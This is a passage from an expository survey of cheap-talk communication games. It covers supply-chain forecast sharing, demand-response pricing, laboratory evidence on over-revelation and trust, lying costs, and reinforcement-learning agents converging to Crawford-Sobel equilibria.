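| 0% | 15 | 75 or more | 0.20 or more | 2 at most | 1 |
| 10% | 21 | 69 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 27 | 63 | 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 33 | 57 | 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 39 | 51 | 0.04 | 4 | 3 |
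| 45% | 42 | 48 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 0 | Full revelation | Full revelation |

With exact profits, the buyer must pay about 13% of the capacity cost before its report can have any effect. A buyer that pays 10% has a single preferred capacity in each state, but each unit of unnecessary capacity costs it only 0.4, which is too little to keep it from exaggerating. Reducing the buyer's bias and making unnecessary capacity costly to it are separate requirements, but raising its share of the capacity cost helps with both.

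Firms can also use contracts designed to elicit forecasts. *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) analyses capacity reservations and advance purchases, for example. But under such contracts the buyer no longer communicates by talk alone.

### A buyer that owns shares in its supplier

A buyer that owns part of its supplier also bears part of the cost of misleading it. *Partial Vertical Ownership, Capacity Investment and Information Exchange in a Supply Chain* (Avinadav and Shamir, 2023) studies a retailer with a passive stake, which shares in the supplier's profit but can't choose the supplier's capacity. It gives the example of Toyota, which held 25% of the parts supplier Denso. In the model, average demand is either low or high, and only the retailer knows which.

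The retailer always reports high demand truthfully. Understating it would reduce both its own sales and the value of its shares. When demand is low, claiming that it is high increases the retailer's sales but leaves the supplier with too much capacity. The retailer tells the truth if

ownership share × supplier's loss ≥ retailer's gain in operating profit

In one of Avinadav and Shamir's numerical illustrations, average demand is either 110 or 120 units, and actual demand is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 units of that average. Capacity costs 11 a unit, the wholesale price is 20 and the retail price is 30. The supplier builds 109 units if it believes demand is low and 119 if it believes demand is high. When demand is low, building 119 units instead of 109 raises average sales by 3 units, which earns the retailer 30 more but loses the supplier 50. The retailer would therefore have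 to own at least 60% of the supplier to have no incentive to overstate low demand, far more than Toyota's stake in Denso.

Avinadav and Shamir show that a wider gap between the two demand levels makes truthful reporting easier. If high demand averaged 130 instead of 120, the false report would lead the supplier to build 129 units. The retailer's gain would hardly change, because demand in the low state never exceeds 120, but the supplier's loss would rise to about 160. A stake of 19% would then be enough for truthful reporting. If the gap were below about 7 units, no stake would be enough. Forecasts that come in steps work similarly, because a sender tells the truth if even the smallest available lie would move the action further than the sender wants.

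At a retail price of 40, ownership can't make the retailer honest even with the original demand levels, because the false report would gain the retailer 60 and still cost the supplier only 50. The supplier considers only its own margin when it chooses capacity, so it builds less than would be best for the two firms together. Even a retailer that owned all the supplier's shares but had no control over it would exaggerate to get it to build more. Avinadav and Shamir prove that some level of ownership below 100% makes truthful talk possible if and only if the firms' combined profit under low demand is higher at the supplier's low capacity than at its high one.

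Ownership also reduces the conflict of interest less than cost sharing does when the forecast can take any value. Suppose the supplier in the constructed example pays the full capacity cost of 4, and the buyer owns all the supplier's shares without controlling it. The buyer then wants capacity to be 45 units above expected demand, while the supplier still builds only 15 above it. The 30-unit difference is a tenth of the range of forecasts, so exact reports are impossible. A share in the supplier's profit makes the buyer bear some of the capacity cost, but it also gives the buyer some of the revenue from extra sales.

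Firms may also choose their shareholdings with communication in mind. In *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, Antić and Persico (2020) model investors who buy shares in a venture before one of them learns how profitable it is and advises another on how much to invest. An investor who is more risk-averse or holds more shares wants a smaller investment. The two agree completely if shareholding multiplied by risk aversion is the same for both.

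Antić and Persico find conditions under which a sender and receiver who can both trade shares in a competitive market end up with holdings that align their interests perfectly. If the receiver can't trade, the sender may buy too few shares, because it gains nothing through the share price from the better information that other shareholders would get. Secret purchases also weaken the incentive to align, since the other side can't respond to a purchase it can't see.

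### Reports that affect more than capacity

In the supply examples above, the buyer's report affects only capacity. The buyer's incentives change if the supplier also uses the report to set the price. Chu, Shamir and Shin (2017), in *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain*, study a supplier that chooses both capacity and the wholesale price after hearing the forecast. The buyer has a reason to exaggerate demand, so that the supplier builds more capacity, but also a reason to understate it, so that the supplier charges less.

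A buyer is tempted to exaggerate demand to secure capacity and to understate it to get a lower price. When the forecast is valuable enough, these temptations balance and the buyer can report truthfully. This works only if the buyer reports before the supplier sets capacity and price, because once the price is fixed, the buyer has a reason only to exaggerate. Chu and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty about demand can make reports more credible and benefit both firms. For general distributions of demand, the buyer reports a range in equilibrium, as some firms do in practice.

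Berman, Fazel-Zarandi and Krass (2019), in *Truthful Cheap Talk*, find another exception. A manufacturer has private information about whether its new product will come out on time, the demand for it, or both. A retailer must divide its limited capacity between that product and another company's existing one. The uncertainty and the retailer's operational flexibility can together make the manufacturer's report truthful in equilibrium.

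A buyer may also know how accurate its forecast is. Lu and Tomlin (2025), in *Credible Cheap-Talk Communication of Private Demand Information*, let the buyer report both its average demand and its forecast accuracy under an ordinary wholesale contract. They find informative equilibria under very general conditions. When the supplier has several sources of capacity, the information can also change the supplier's decisions and raise its profit.

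A buyer that always wants more capacity may still have no reason to lie about its forecast. Suppose one forecast puts demand between 50 and 150 units and another puts it between 98 and 138, with all values in each range equally likely. A supplier that wants an 80% chance of meeting demand builds 130 units in either case, so the buyer gains nothing by misreporting which forecast it has. With only one source of capacity, however, the supplier has no use for knowing which forecast the buyer has.

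Now suppose the supplier earns 10 on each unit, before production and capacity costs, and has two sources. Dedicated capacity costs 4 a unit to reserve and nothing to use. Flexible capacity costs 1 to reserve and 5 to use. The supplier reserves 130 units in total, because at that point another flexible unit has a 20% chance of being needed and would earn 5 if it were, which just covers the reservation cost of 1. Replacing a flexible unit with a dedicated one costs 3 more in advance and saves 5 if the unit is needed, so it is worthwhile only for units with at least a 60% chance of being needed. The supplier therefore reserves 90 dedicated units and 40 flexible ones with the uncertain forecast, and 114 dedicated and 16 flexible with the more accurate one.

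The buyer is indifferent to the mix because its sales depend only on the total, while the supplier gains by choosing the right mix. The buyer still can't credibly convey anything that would raise the total. Lu and Tomlin also find that improving the set of capacity sources can hurt the supplier, because the buyer may then reveal less. This can happen if the improvement affects the source that would give the highest optimal service level on its own, which is the flexible source in the example.

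### When the bias changes direction

In the cost-sharing example, the buyer wants 12 more units than the supplier in every state. In other settings, such as electricity use, a sender may want more than the receiver in some states and less in others. Larrousse, Beaude and Lasaulce (2014), in *Crawford-Sobel meet Lloyd-Max on the grid*, first applied the cheap-talk model to a consumer who reports a need for power to an aggregator, a company that coordinates many customers' electricity use.

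*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many consumers with different needs. A regulated aggregator announces a price per unit of electricity. Each consumer then learns how much it values consumption and sends a non-binding report of that value, perhaps by choosing from a short menu of urgency levels. Munif and colleagues note that home energy systems or software agents could send the reports. The aggregator decides how much electricity each consumer gets, aiming to maximize total benefit minus the cost of supply.

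The conflict arises because the consumer pays a fixed price per unit, while the cost of supplying another unit rises with consumption. In a constructed example, a single household values its first kilowatt-hour at ω cents and each further one at 1 cent less than the last. The cost of supplying another kilowatt-hour starts at 4 cents and rises by 1 cent with each one consumed. The value ω is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 14, and the price is 8 cents.

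The household wants to consume until another unit is worth only 8 cents to it, so it wants ω − 8 units. The aggregator wants consumption to stop where another unit is worth what it costs to supply, at (ω − 4)/2 units. Both want 4 units when ω is 12. When ω is 14, the household wants 6 and the aggregator wants 5. When ω is 10, the household wants 2 and the aggregator wants 3. The household is therefore tempted to exaggerate how far its needs are from 12, which Munif and colleagues call an outward bias.

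Munif and colleagues show that an outward bias allows equilibria with any finite number of messages, and with infinitely many. With a constant bias b in the uniform-quadratic case, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so only a few can fit. In the household example, where two intervals meet, the one farther from 12 must be longer than the other by four times the distance from 12 to their shared boundary. This difference shrinks to zero as the boundary approaches 12, so ever shorter intervals can fit around that point.

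The extra messages add very little information, however. An equilibrium with two messages has its boundary at 12, and one with four has boundaries at about 11.67, 12 and 12.33. Even with infinitely many messages, the two outermost ones cover the ranges from 10 to about 11.66 and from 12.34 to 14. Munif and colleagues prove that the welfare lost relative to full information depends on how much variance in the consumers' values remains after the reports. In the household example, two messages achieve 75% of the possible gain over no communication, four achieve 85.4%, and infinitely many achieve 85.7%.

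The price determines where the two sides agree. At 8 cents, they agree in the middle of the range. Between 7 and 9 cents, the point of agreement stays within the range and the number of messages has no limit. At other prices, the household's bias has the same direction for every possible value, and the number of messages is finite. Below 6.5 or above 9.5 cents, the household can't convey anything.

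When there are many consumers, each one's report affects how much electricity the others get, so each one's best message could depend on what the others report. Munif and colleagues show that it doesn't if the same consumers receive electricity regardless of what anyone reports. Each consumer can then treat the others' reports as averaging out to what the aggregator already expected, and a single price minimizes the average squared bias of all consumers at once. That price equals the expected cost of supplying one more unit when the aggregator distributes electricity efficiently.

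Munif and colleagues tested this numerically with 15 consumers in three groups. At the best price, $9.51 per megawatt-hour, the reports achieved 98.9% of the gain that full communication would bring, with at most 20 messages per consumer. When the price was 1% higher, the largest number of messages they could confirm fell to 9, 5 and 4 in the three groups.

Both results follow from how little the two sides disagree. When a consumer's preferred consumption rises by one unit, the aggregator's rises by about 0.97, compared with 0.5 in the household example, so reports can be much more precise. But when two preferences change at almost the same rate, a small price change greatly shifts the point where they agree. For the first group, whose values range from $10 to $15, a 1% price increase moves that point by about $3, from the middle of the range to beyond its upper end.

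These figures also depend on which equilibrium the consumers reach. When Munif and colleagues randomly drew each consumer's number of messages, from 1 to 12, the median outcome at the best price was 87.9% of the possible gain. Their aggregator ignores the revenue from the price it sets, so it can choose a price that improves communication. A profit-seeking aggregator would also have to weigh that revenue.

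In a separate test with three consumers and more steeply rising supply costs, Munif and colleagues compared a calibrated aggregator with one that took reports at face value. At the best price, the face-value aggregator did slightly better, achieving 97.4% of the possible gain compared with 93.8%. Its consumers misreported to get the amounts they wanted, but those amounts were close to what the aggregator wanted, and it kept the detail that intervals leave out. When the price was wrong by up to 15%, the face-value aggregator's worst result was −123%, so it would have done better to ignore the reports. The calibrated aggregator never did worse than it would have without communication.

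## Do people report more truthfully than the theory predicts?

When interests differ widely, people in laboratory experiments reveal more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, even though most of their reports are false. AI agents need not behave like people or like the players in the theory, so it helps to compare them with both. Agents built on language models may also have learned human habits from the text they were trained on, since people wrote it.

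### Exaggerated numbers that still inform

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory mainly on undergraduates in Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender a state of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, all equally likely. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which number it had seen, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, while the sender wanted an action 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 above it. No two participants were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

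The states are 2 apart, so full revelation is an equilibrium for a bias of up to 1. At a bias of 1.2, the sender can at best separate 1 and 3 from the higher numbers. At 2, the sender can only separate 1 from the rest, and at 4 babbling is the only equilibrium. The table compares these predictions with behaviour, using correlations from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Each cell gives the predicted correlation, then the observed one.

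| Bias | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Senders conveyed less information as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but they still conveyed some at a bias of 4. At the two middle biases, the evidence that senders revealed more than predicted is weaker than the table suggests. Cai and Wang calculated the predicted correlations between state and message by assuming that senders choose at random among the numbers in an interval. If senders instead used one fixed number for each interval, the same equilibria would give correlations of 0.87 and 0.71, only slightly below those observed. Two further sessions with somewhat different rules gave higher correlations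 at a bias of 2 (0.84 and 0.86). At a bias of 4, the predicted correlation is zero however senders choose their numbers.

Most messages at that bias were nevertheless false. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 cases, and the number that the receiver saw matched the state in only 29% of all cases and 16% of those where the state was below 9. But the exaggerated messages still gave information about the state. In state 1 senders most often said "5", the action they wanted, and they were much more likely to say "9" in high states than in low ones. The average state was 2.9 after a message of "1" and 6.0 after a message of "9".

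Receivers used these clues badly. After the message "9" they chose 6.6 on average, which was too high. They earned an average of 65.8 points a round, but could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders gained from this, earning 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

The messages were still useful to a receiver who knew how senders actually behaved. In a session of 31 rounds at a bias of 4, Cai and Wang calculated that such a receiver could have earned 76.6 points a round, about 5 more than by ignoring the messages. A receiver who believed every message would have earned 58.2, which is over 13 points worse than ignoring them.

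Participants did not drift towards babbling during that session, as the correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. However, each participant saw only the outcomes of their own games, and 31 rounds may be too few for babbling to develop. In earlier experiments by Andreas Blume and colleagues, which ran for 60 rounds and showed everyone a summary of past play, senders revealed less over time and receivers became less gullible. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with privately known preferences competed to influence one receiver. They also revealed more than predicted at first, but they exaggerated more as they gained experience, and communication broke down.

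Over-revelation doesn't seem to depend on one group of students or on deference to experts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it among Taiwanese participants in a related game. Cai and Wang tested whether receivers defer to experts by giving senders a signal that had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random number, and the results hardly changed.

### Forecasts that should carry no information

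The forecast-sharing experiment of Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) is a harder test, because standard theory predicts that its reports will have no influence. Participants played a manufacturer (the buyer) and its supplier in four treatments, which combined high or low capacity cost with high or low demand uncertainty. In all four, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers built more capacity after higher reports.

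The relationship was weakest when both cost and uncertainty were high. Even then, when the forecast was 10 units higher, the report was 6.5 units higher on average, and when the report was 10 units higher, capacity was 6.3 units higher. Only eight people took part in that treatment, though they played 100 rounds.

In 2023, Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated this treatment with far more people, 44 at the University of Michigan and 46 at Cornell, in *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*. The pandemic had made three-hour sessions hard to fill, so they ran 30 rounds instead of 100, with new software and a new random partner in each round. The table gives the average change that accompanied a one-unit rise.

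| Participants | Report, per unit of forecast | Capacity, per unit of report |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all 100 rounds | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Original, first 30 rounds | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Michigan | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Cornell | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Leider and colleagues found that all the replicated relationships were statistically significant. But the reports were far from honest. Forecasts ranged from 100 to 400 units. On the line that best fits the Cornell data, a manufacturer with a forecast of 100 reported about 180, while one with a forecast of 400 reported about 395. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from manufacturers with low forecasts.

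Suppliers responded by building about 156 units in the first case and 287 in the second. Capacity cost them 60 a unit and each unit sold brought in 75, so a supplier that knew the forecast should have built 45 units less than expected demand, which is 55 units in the first case and 355 in the second. The reports moved capacity in the right direction, but the difference between the two cases was only about 131 units when it should have been 300.

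Those errors could come from distrust or from the difficulty of choosing capacity under uncertainty. People facing such decisions tend to choose quantities too close to average demand even when they have all the relevant facts. Özer, Zheng and Ren (2014), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, separated the two causes by adding a control task. Each participant first made 15 production decisions using computer forecasts they knew to be truthful. In the next 15 rounds, half the participants sent forecasts and the other half chose how much to produce.

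Suppose a supplier produces 20 units less than the forecast when the computer provides it, and 50 units less than the reported forecast when a person does. The first 20 units reflect how the supplier handles uncertain demand, and the extra 30 measure its distrust of the person. The less the person's reports exceed the actual forecast on average, the more trustworthy the person is.

Özer and colleagues studied 186 participants in China and the United States, some of whom dealt with a partner in the other country in real time. In one-off dealings, the Chinese participants were less trusting and less trustworthy than the American ones. Chinese participants trusted American partners more than Chinese ones, mainly because they expected Americans to be more trusting and trustworthy. When the same partners dealt with each other repeatedly, Chinese pairs gained more in efficiency than American pairs.

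Financial incentives were the same across these comparisons, so the conflict of interest between the two sides can't explain the results. How much information gets through also depends on what each side expects of the other.

In *Network Trust and Trust Behaviors Among Executives in Supply Chain Interactions*, Choi, Özer and Zheng (2018) found that trust and trustworthiness also affected the decisions of executives with an average of 17 years of work experience in a forecast-sharing experiment. They estimate that improving both could raise expected profit by up to 41% for the supplier, 6% for the retailer and 5% for the supply chain as a whole. The supplier has the most to gain because it pays for capacity built on a bad forecast.

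### Honesty, trust or limited foresight?

Özer, Zheng and Chen explain their results by trust, which they treat as a matter of degree. A simple way to write this is to give each side a number. The supplier's estimate of the forecast is

α × report + (1 − α) × the estimate it would make without the report

where α is its trust, from 0 to 1. The buyer feels a cost β for each unit by which its report departs from the truth. A supplier with α = 0.6 that would otherwise expect demand of 250 responds to a report of 300 by expecting 280.

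Exaggerating by one more unit then raises capacity by α units, each of which the buyer can sell only if demand exceeds capacity. The buyer therefore goes on exaggerating as long as

α × buyer's margin × P(demand exceeds capacity) > β

A buyer is more tempted to exaggerate when the supplier trusts it more, so a trusting supplier needs a more trustworthy buyer. High capacity costs add to the temptation, because the supplier builds less and the buyer runs short more often. They also increase the supplier's loss from trusting an exaggerated report. This fits Özer, Zheng and Chen's finding that capacity cost significantly affected both trust and trustworthiness.

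The two numbers measure behaviour, not its cause. A sender might tell the truth because lying feels wrong, or because they haven't thought through how the receiver will react. Level-k theories, which model limited strategic reasoning, start with a sender who always tells the truth and a receiver who always believes the sender. People at each higher level choose the best response to someone at the level below.

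With a bias of 4, a level-1 sender expects to be believed, so it reports the action it wants, which is "5" in state 1, "7" in state 3 and "9" in any higher state. Language models that announce the state plus their own bias follow almost the same rule. A level-1 receiver subtracts the exaggeration, choosing 1 after "5" and 3 after "7". After "9" it chooses 7, the average of the three states in which the sender says "9". A level-2 sender expects these corrections and says "9" in every state. A level-2 receiver expects that and always chooses 5. Babbling appears after only two steps of reasoning, but messages still carry information in a population where some people stop earlier.

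Cai and Wang sorted their 32 participants in the 31-round session by the rule that each followed at least 60% of the time.

| Rule | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth, or believes every message | 2 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Best response to how others actually behaved | 4 | 9 |
| No clear rule | 8 | 6 |

This mixture can reproduce the results closely, but the fit depends on what we assume about the people without a clear rule. If they act at random half the time and follow the truthful, believing rule otherwise, the predicted correlation between state and message is 0.39, compared with 0.38 in the session. If they split their time between that rule and level 1, the prediction is 0.53. A different model, in which people know how others behave but sometimes make mistakes, gives 0.33. We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation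 is right.

A dislike of lying can explain why senders' messages are informative, but it can't explain why receivers would earn less than they could by ignoring the messages if they understood the senders' habits. The two participants who almost always told the truth as senders also usually believed what they heard as receivers. If they had understood the temptation to exaggerate and chosen to resist it, they would have had no reason to trust everyone else. Cai and Wang also calculate that always telling the truth earned a sender 22.8 points a round, compared with 48.7 for always saying "9".

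In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed an experiment to separate the explanations by asking people what they expected of their opponents. Pairs of teammates exchanged written advice before each decision. In the main game, the sender saw whether a color was blue or green and could say "blue", "green" or "either". If the color was blue, the sender and receiver wanted the same action. If it was green, the sender would get only 10 by revealing it, but could get 30 by passing it off as blue or 50 by leaving the receiver undecided.

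Babbling is the only equilibrium outcome and gives the receiver a payoff of 50, but receivers averaged 57.6. Senders who saw blue said "blue" 93% of the time. Those who saw green said "either" 53% of the time and "blue" 43% of the time, and almost never said "green". "Either" is a true statement, but 92% of the time it came from senders who had seen green, so a receiver with accurate beliefs about senders' behavior could learn a lot from it.

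Most of this truthfulness was profitable, given what the senders believed. Lafky and colleagues found that 85% of messages maximized the sender's expected payoff if receivers behaved as the sender anticipated. Many senders expected receivers to take "either" literally and choose the safe action, which was worth 50 to both sides. Only 7% of senders' stated beliefs matched the equilibrium. Payoffs were mentioned in 95% of the written advice, and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6%.

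When senders who had seen green didn't send the most profitable message, they usually lied. These lies made up 24% of all messages about green, while true messages that cost the sender money made up 6%. The lies could be due to mistakes or a taste for risk, but not to honesty. However, the game was a weak test of honesty, because a sender could say "either" without lying or losing money.

The same participants also played a dice game with no opponent, in which they were paid according to the number they reported. Many reported honestly even though it reduced their pay, and average earnings were 50 out of a possible 60. But honesty about the dice did little to predict honesty towards an opponent. Of those who had been honest about the dice, 60% were fully truthful about the color, compared with 53% of those who had lied, a difference small enough to be chance. Lafky and colleagues also told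 participants whether a round would count towards their opponent's pay, but this made no detectable difference to how participants communicated.

Some people dislike lying to others. As Lafky and colleagues note, Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that people turned down a gain more often when it required a lie than when it didn't. In games like these, though, mistaken beliefs about the other side explain more of the over-revelation than a dislike of lying does. This matters in practice because experience can correct a belief without changing how someone feels about lying.

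### When lying has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, adds a cost of misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost may be discomfort, the effort of falsifying records or the risk of a penalty. In the simplest version, a sender in state ω that claims to be in state m loses

k(m − ω)²

on top of its loss from the receiver's action. If k is zero, talk is cheap. If k is 1, misstating the forecast by 10 units costs the sender as much as getting 10 units too many or too few.

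A sender would exaggerate even if everyone believed it, because the benefit of a very small lie is proportional to its size, while the loss depends on the square of that size and is therefore negligible. The receiver knows this and discounts what it hears. If the sender then told the truth, the receiver would underestimate the sender's state, so the sender has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

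To keep a sender in one state from imitating a slightly higher one, the higher claim must cost enough extra to cancel the benefit. Moving the receiver's action up slightly is worth 2b per unit to the sender, and raising the claim costs 2k(m − ω) per unit. If m(ω) is the claim made in state ω, the two balance when claims rise with the state at the rate

m′(ω) = b / [k(m(ω) − ω)]

In the equilibria that Kartik studies, the sender in state 0 tells the truth, and exaggeration grows towards b/k as the state rises. When the state is low, the receiver can work out exactly what it is from the inflated claim. But because claims exceed the true state, they reach the highest possible value before the state does. Above some cutoff, all senders claim the maximum, so the receiver can't tell those states apart.

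The buyer's agent with a bias of 10 units illustrates this. The table applies Kartik's conditions to it for two levels of lying cost.

| | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts revealed exactly | None | Below 32 | Below 86 |
| Claim when the forecast is 10 | No fixed meaning | 48 | 18 |
| Claim when the forecast is 30 | No fixed meaning | 89 | 40 |
| Forecasts pooled together | 0–30 and 30–100 | 32–46 and 46–100 | 86–100 |
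| Supplier's average squared error | 308 | 132 | 2 |

With k = 1, a buyer's agent with a forecast of 86 is indifferent between revealing it and joining the pool. If it claims 96, it overstates its forecast by 10 units, and the supplier's agent builds 86, which is 10 too few. If it claims 100, it overstates its forecast by 14 units, but the supplier's agent builds 93, which is only 3 too few. The total loss is the same in both cases.

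With k = 0.1, the buyer's agent exaggerates more and reveals less. All agents with forecasts above 32 claim 100, but the supplier's agent can still distinguish two groups among them if each group words the claim differently. Kartik allows for this by assuming that the sender has many ways to make the same literal claim. As k falls towards zero, everyone can claim the maximum, and the supplier's agent can then use the wording to infer only which interval the forecast is in, with the same coarse intervals as in cheap talk. Reports approach the truth as k grows very large.

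The human data only partly fit Kartik's model. Senders exaggerated most when their news was bad, and "9" was by far the most common message when the bias was 4. But unlike the receivers in the model, the human receivers didn't know exactly how much to discount the messages.

### How lying costs change the closeness condition

With cheap talk, a report carries information only if b is below 1/4, but a lying cost raises that limit. Suppose every sender claims the maximum, so the receiver learns nothing and chooses 1/2. A sender in state 0 loses (1/2 − b)² + k by making the same claim. If it admits its state, the receiver chooses 0 and it loses b². It prefers to join the others only if k is at most b − 1/4. In Kartik's class of equilibria, reports are therefore informative whenever

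b < 1/4 + k

A buyer's agent with a bias of 30 units can convey no information by cheap talk, but it can convey some once k exceeds 0.05. Exact reports of every state remain impossible for any positive bias, however large k is, because the smallest lies carry almost no penalty.

That last result depends on how the cost of lying changes with the size of the lie. If every lie carried the same fixed cost, a sender whose reports the receiver believed would tell the truth whenever that cost was at least b², the most it could gain by lying. If the cost were β per unit of misstatement, truth-telling would be an equilibrium for any bias up to β/2. People or agents who object to even small lies could therefore report exactly despite some conflict of interest, while those who object only to big lies could not.

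Senders with no objection to lying can also behave as if they had a lying cost. Kartik shows that this can happen when the receiver might take claims at face value. An extreme claim might lead such a receiver to go further than the sender wants, so the sender has a reason to keep its exaggeration in proportion to the truth. A chance q of meeting such a receiver acts much like a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest when the sender claims the state plus the bias instead of the truth. For a buyer's agent with a bias of 30 units, a chance of about 10% is enough to make its reports informative to a supplier's agent that can interpret them.

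## Do agents that learn from rewards reach the predicted equilibria?

Simple learning programs often settle near the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel's theory, although nobody programs the theory into them. But if the receiver adapts faster than the sender and the sender always keeps experimenting a little, play doesn't settle. The messages keep changing their meaning, and in simulations they carry more information than they would in the best equilibrium.

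Unlike people, the simplest learning agents start such games without a language or expectations about other players, so their behavior shows what payoffs alone can produce.

### How a learner chooses its messages

A reinforcement learner tries different choices and repeats those that led to high payoffs. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) used one of the simplest kinds of learner for both sender and receiver. The sender keeps a table of estimated payoffs for sending each message in each state, and the receiver keeps a similar table for taking each action after each message.

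In each round the computer draws a state. The sender looks up its estimates for that state and picks a message, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes another. The receiver looks up its estimates for that message and picks an action in the same way. Each agent then updates the single entry it used:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one payoff moves the estimate. With α = 0.1, an estimate of −0.05 followed by a payoff of −0.01 becomes −0.046. After 23 updates, an old payoff makes up less than 1% of the estimate.

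The agent uses a rule called softmax to decide how often to experiment. It picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the option's estimate and τ is a number called the temperature. If two messages have estimates of −0.01 and −0.04, the agent picks the better one 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 95% of the time at 0.01. Programmers usually start with a high temperature and lower it as the agent learns.

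If the receiver never changed its behavior, the sender would face an ordinary decision problem, and standard results guarantee that it would learn the best response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this guarantee fails when both agents learn, because each agent's best choice changes as the other's behavior changes.

Agents that learn from rewards can miss the best outcome even when their rewards are identical. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two agents each pick one of three actions. Both get 10 if they both pick the first, 6 if they both pick the second and 4 if they both pick the third. If one picks the first and the other the second, both lose 20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While a partner is still choosing at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Both agents therefore learn to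 pick the third action and get 4 instead of 10.

### Early experiments with neural networks

Early results suggested that learning agents wouldn't talk to each other unless they shared a goal. In *Emergent communication through negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only how much it valued each item, not how much the other agent did. Some pairs could exchange strings of symbols with no preset meaning, which is cheap talk. Others could exchange proposals, which bound the agent that made them if the other accepted. Self-interested agents were rewarded for their own share, while "prosocial" agents were rewarded for the sum of both shares. The table gives the average joint reward as a fraction of the maximum.

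| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Proposals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol and gained nothing from communicating, while prosocial agents used symbols to reach almost the best possible division. Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and they saw this as consistent with Crawford and Sobel. However, Crawford and Sobel predict partial communication when interests differ only a little, and the experiment didn't test that case, because its agents either cared only about themselves or had identical goals. Cao and colleagues also suspected that the self-interested agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for a misleading message.

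Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, studied the cases in between, using a sender-receiver game in which the conflict of interest could vary by degrees. Agents trained with standard algorithms communicated even when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests were closer. But the states in this game lie on a circle, and Condorelli and Furlan point out that nobody has worked out the game's equilibria. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that closer preferences lead to more communication, but it doesn't show whether the agents reached an equilibrium.

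### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan studied Crawford and Sobel's own game, where the equilibria are known. The state could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. The sender had six messages and the receiver had eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both agents learned at the same rate, and their temperature fell towards zero, so experimentation eventually died out. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of up to ten million rounds each at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

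With states 0.2 apart, full revelation is an equilibrium for a bias of up to 0.1. For larger biases, the table shows the groups of states that follow from Crawford and Sobel's boundary conditions, adapted to six states. The percentage is the normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Second most informative |
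|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2–0.4 / 0.6–1 (56%) | 0–0.2 / 0.4–1 (36%) |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0–0.2 / 0.4–1 (36%) | 0 / 0.2–1 (25%) |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 / 0.2–1 (25%) | Babbling (0%) |
| Above 0.3 | Babbling (0%) | None |

Every simulation in this basic version converged, most of them to an exact equilibrium. The exceptions were at a few biases near 0.1, where full revelation stops being an equilibrium, and near 0.3, where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. In those cases, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response, less than 1% of what the receiver loses under babbling.

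The messages carried less information as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Condorelli and Furlan found that they dropped to the second when the sender became nearly indifferent between two messages. At a bias of 0.14, for example, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.14. In the three-group equilibrium, its own message leads to an action of 0, which is 0.14 too low, and the next message leads to 0.3, which is 0.16 too high. A small error in the sender's estimates is enough to make it switch to the next message.

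At biases below 0.1, the agents communicated less than they could have. They revealed every state only when the bias was almost zero. By the time the bias reached about 0.05, they had dropped to the three-group equilibrium, even though full revelation was still possible.

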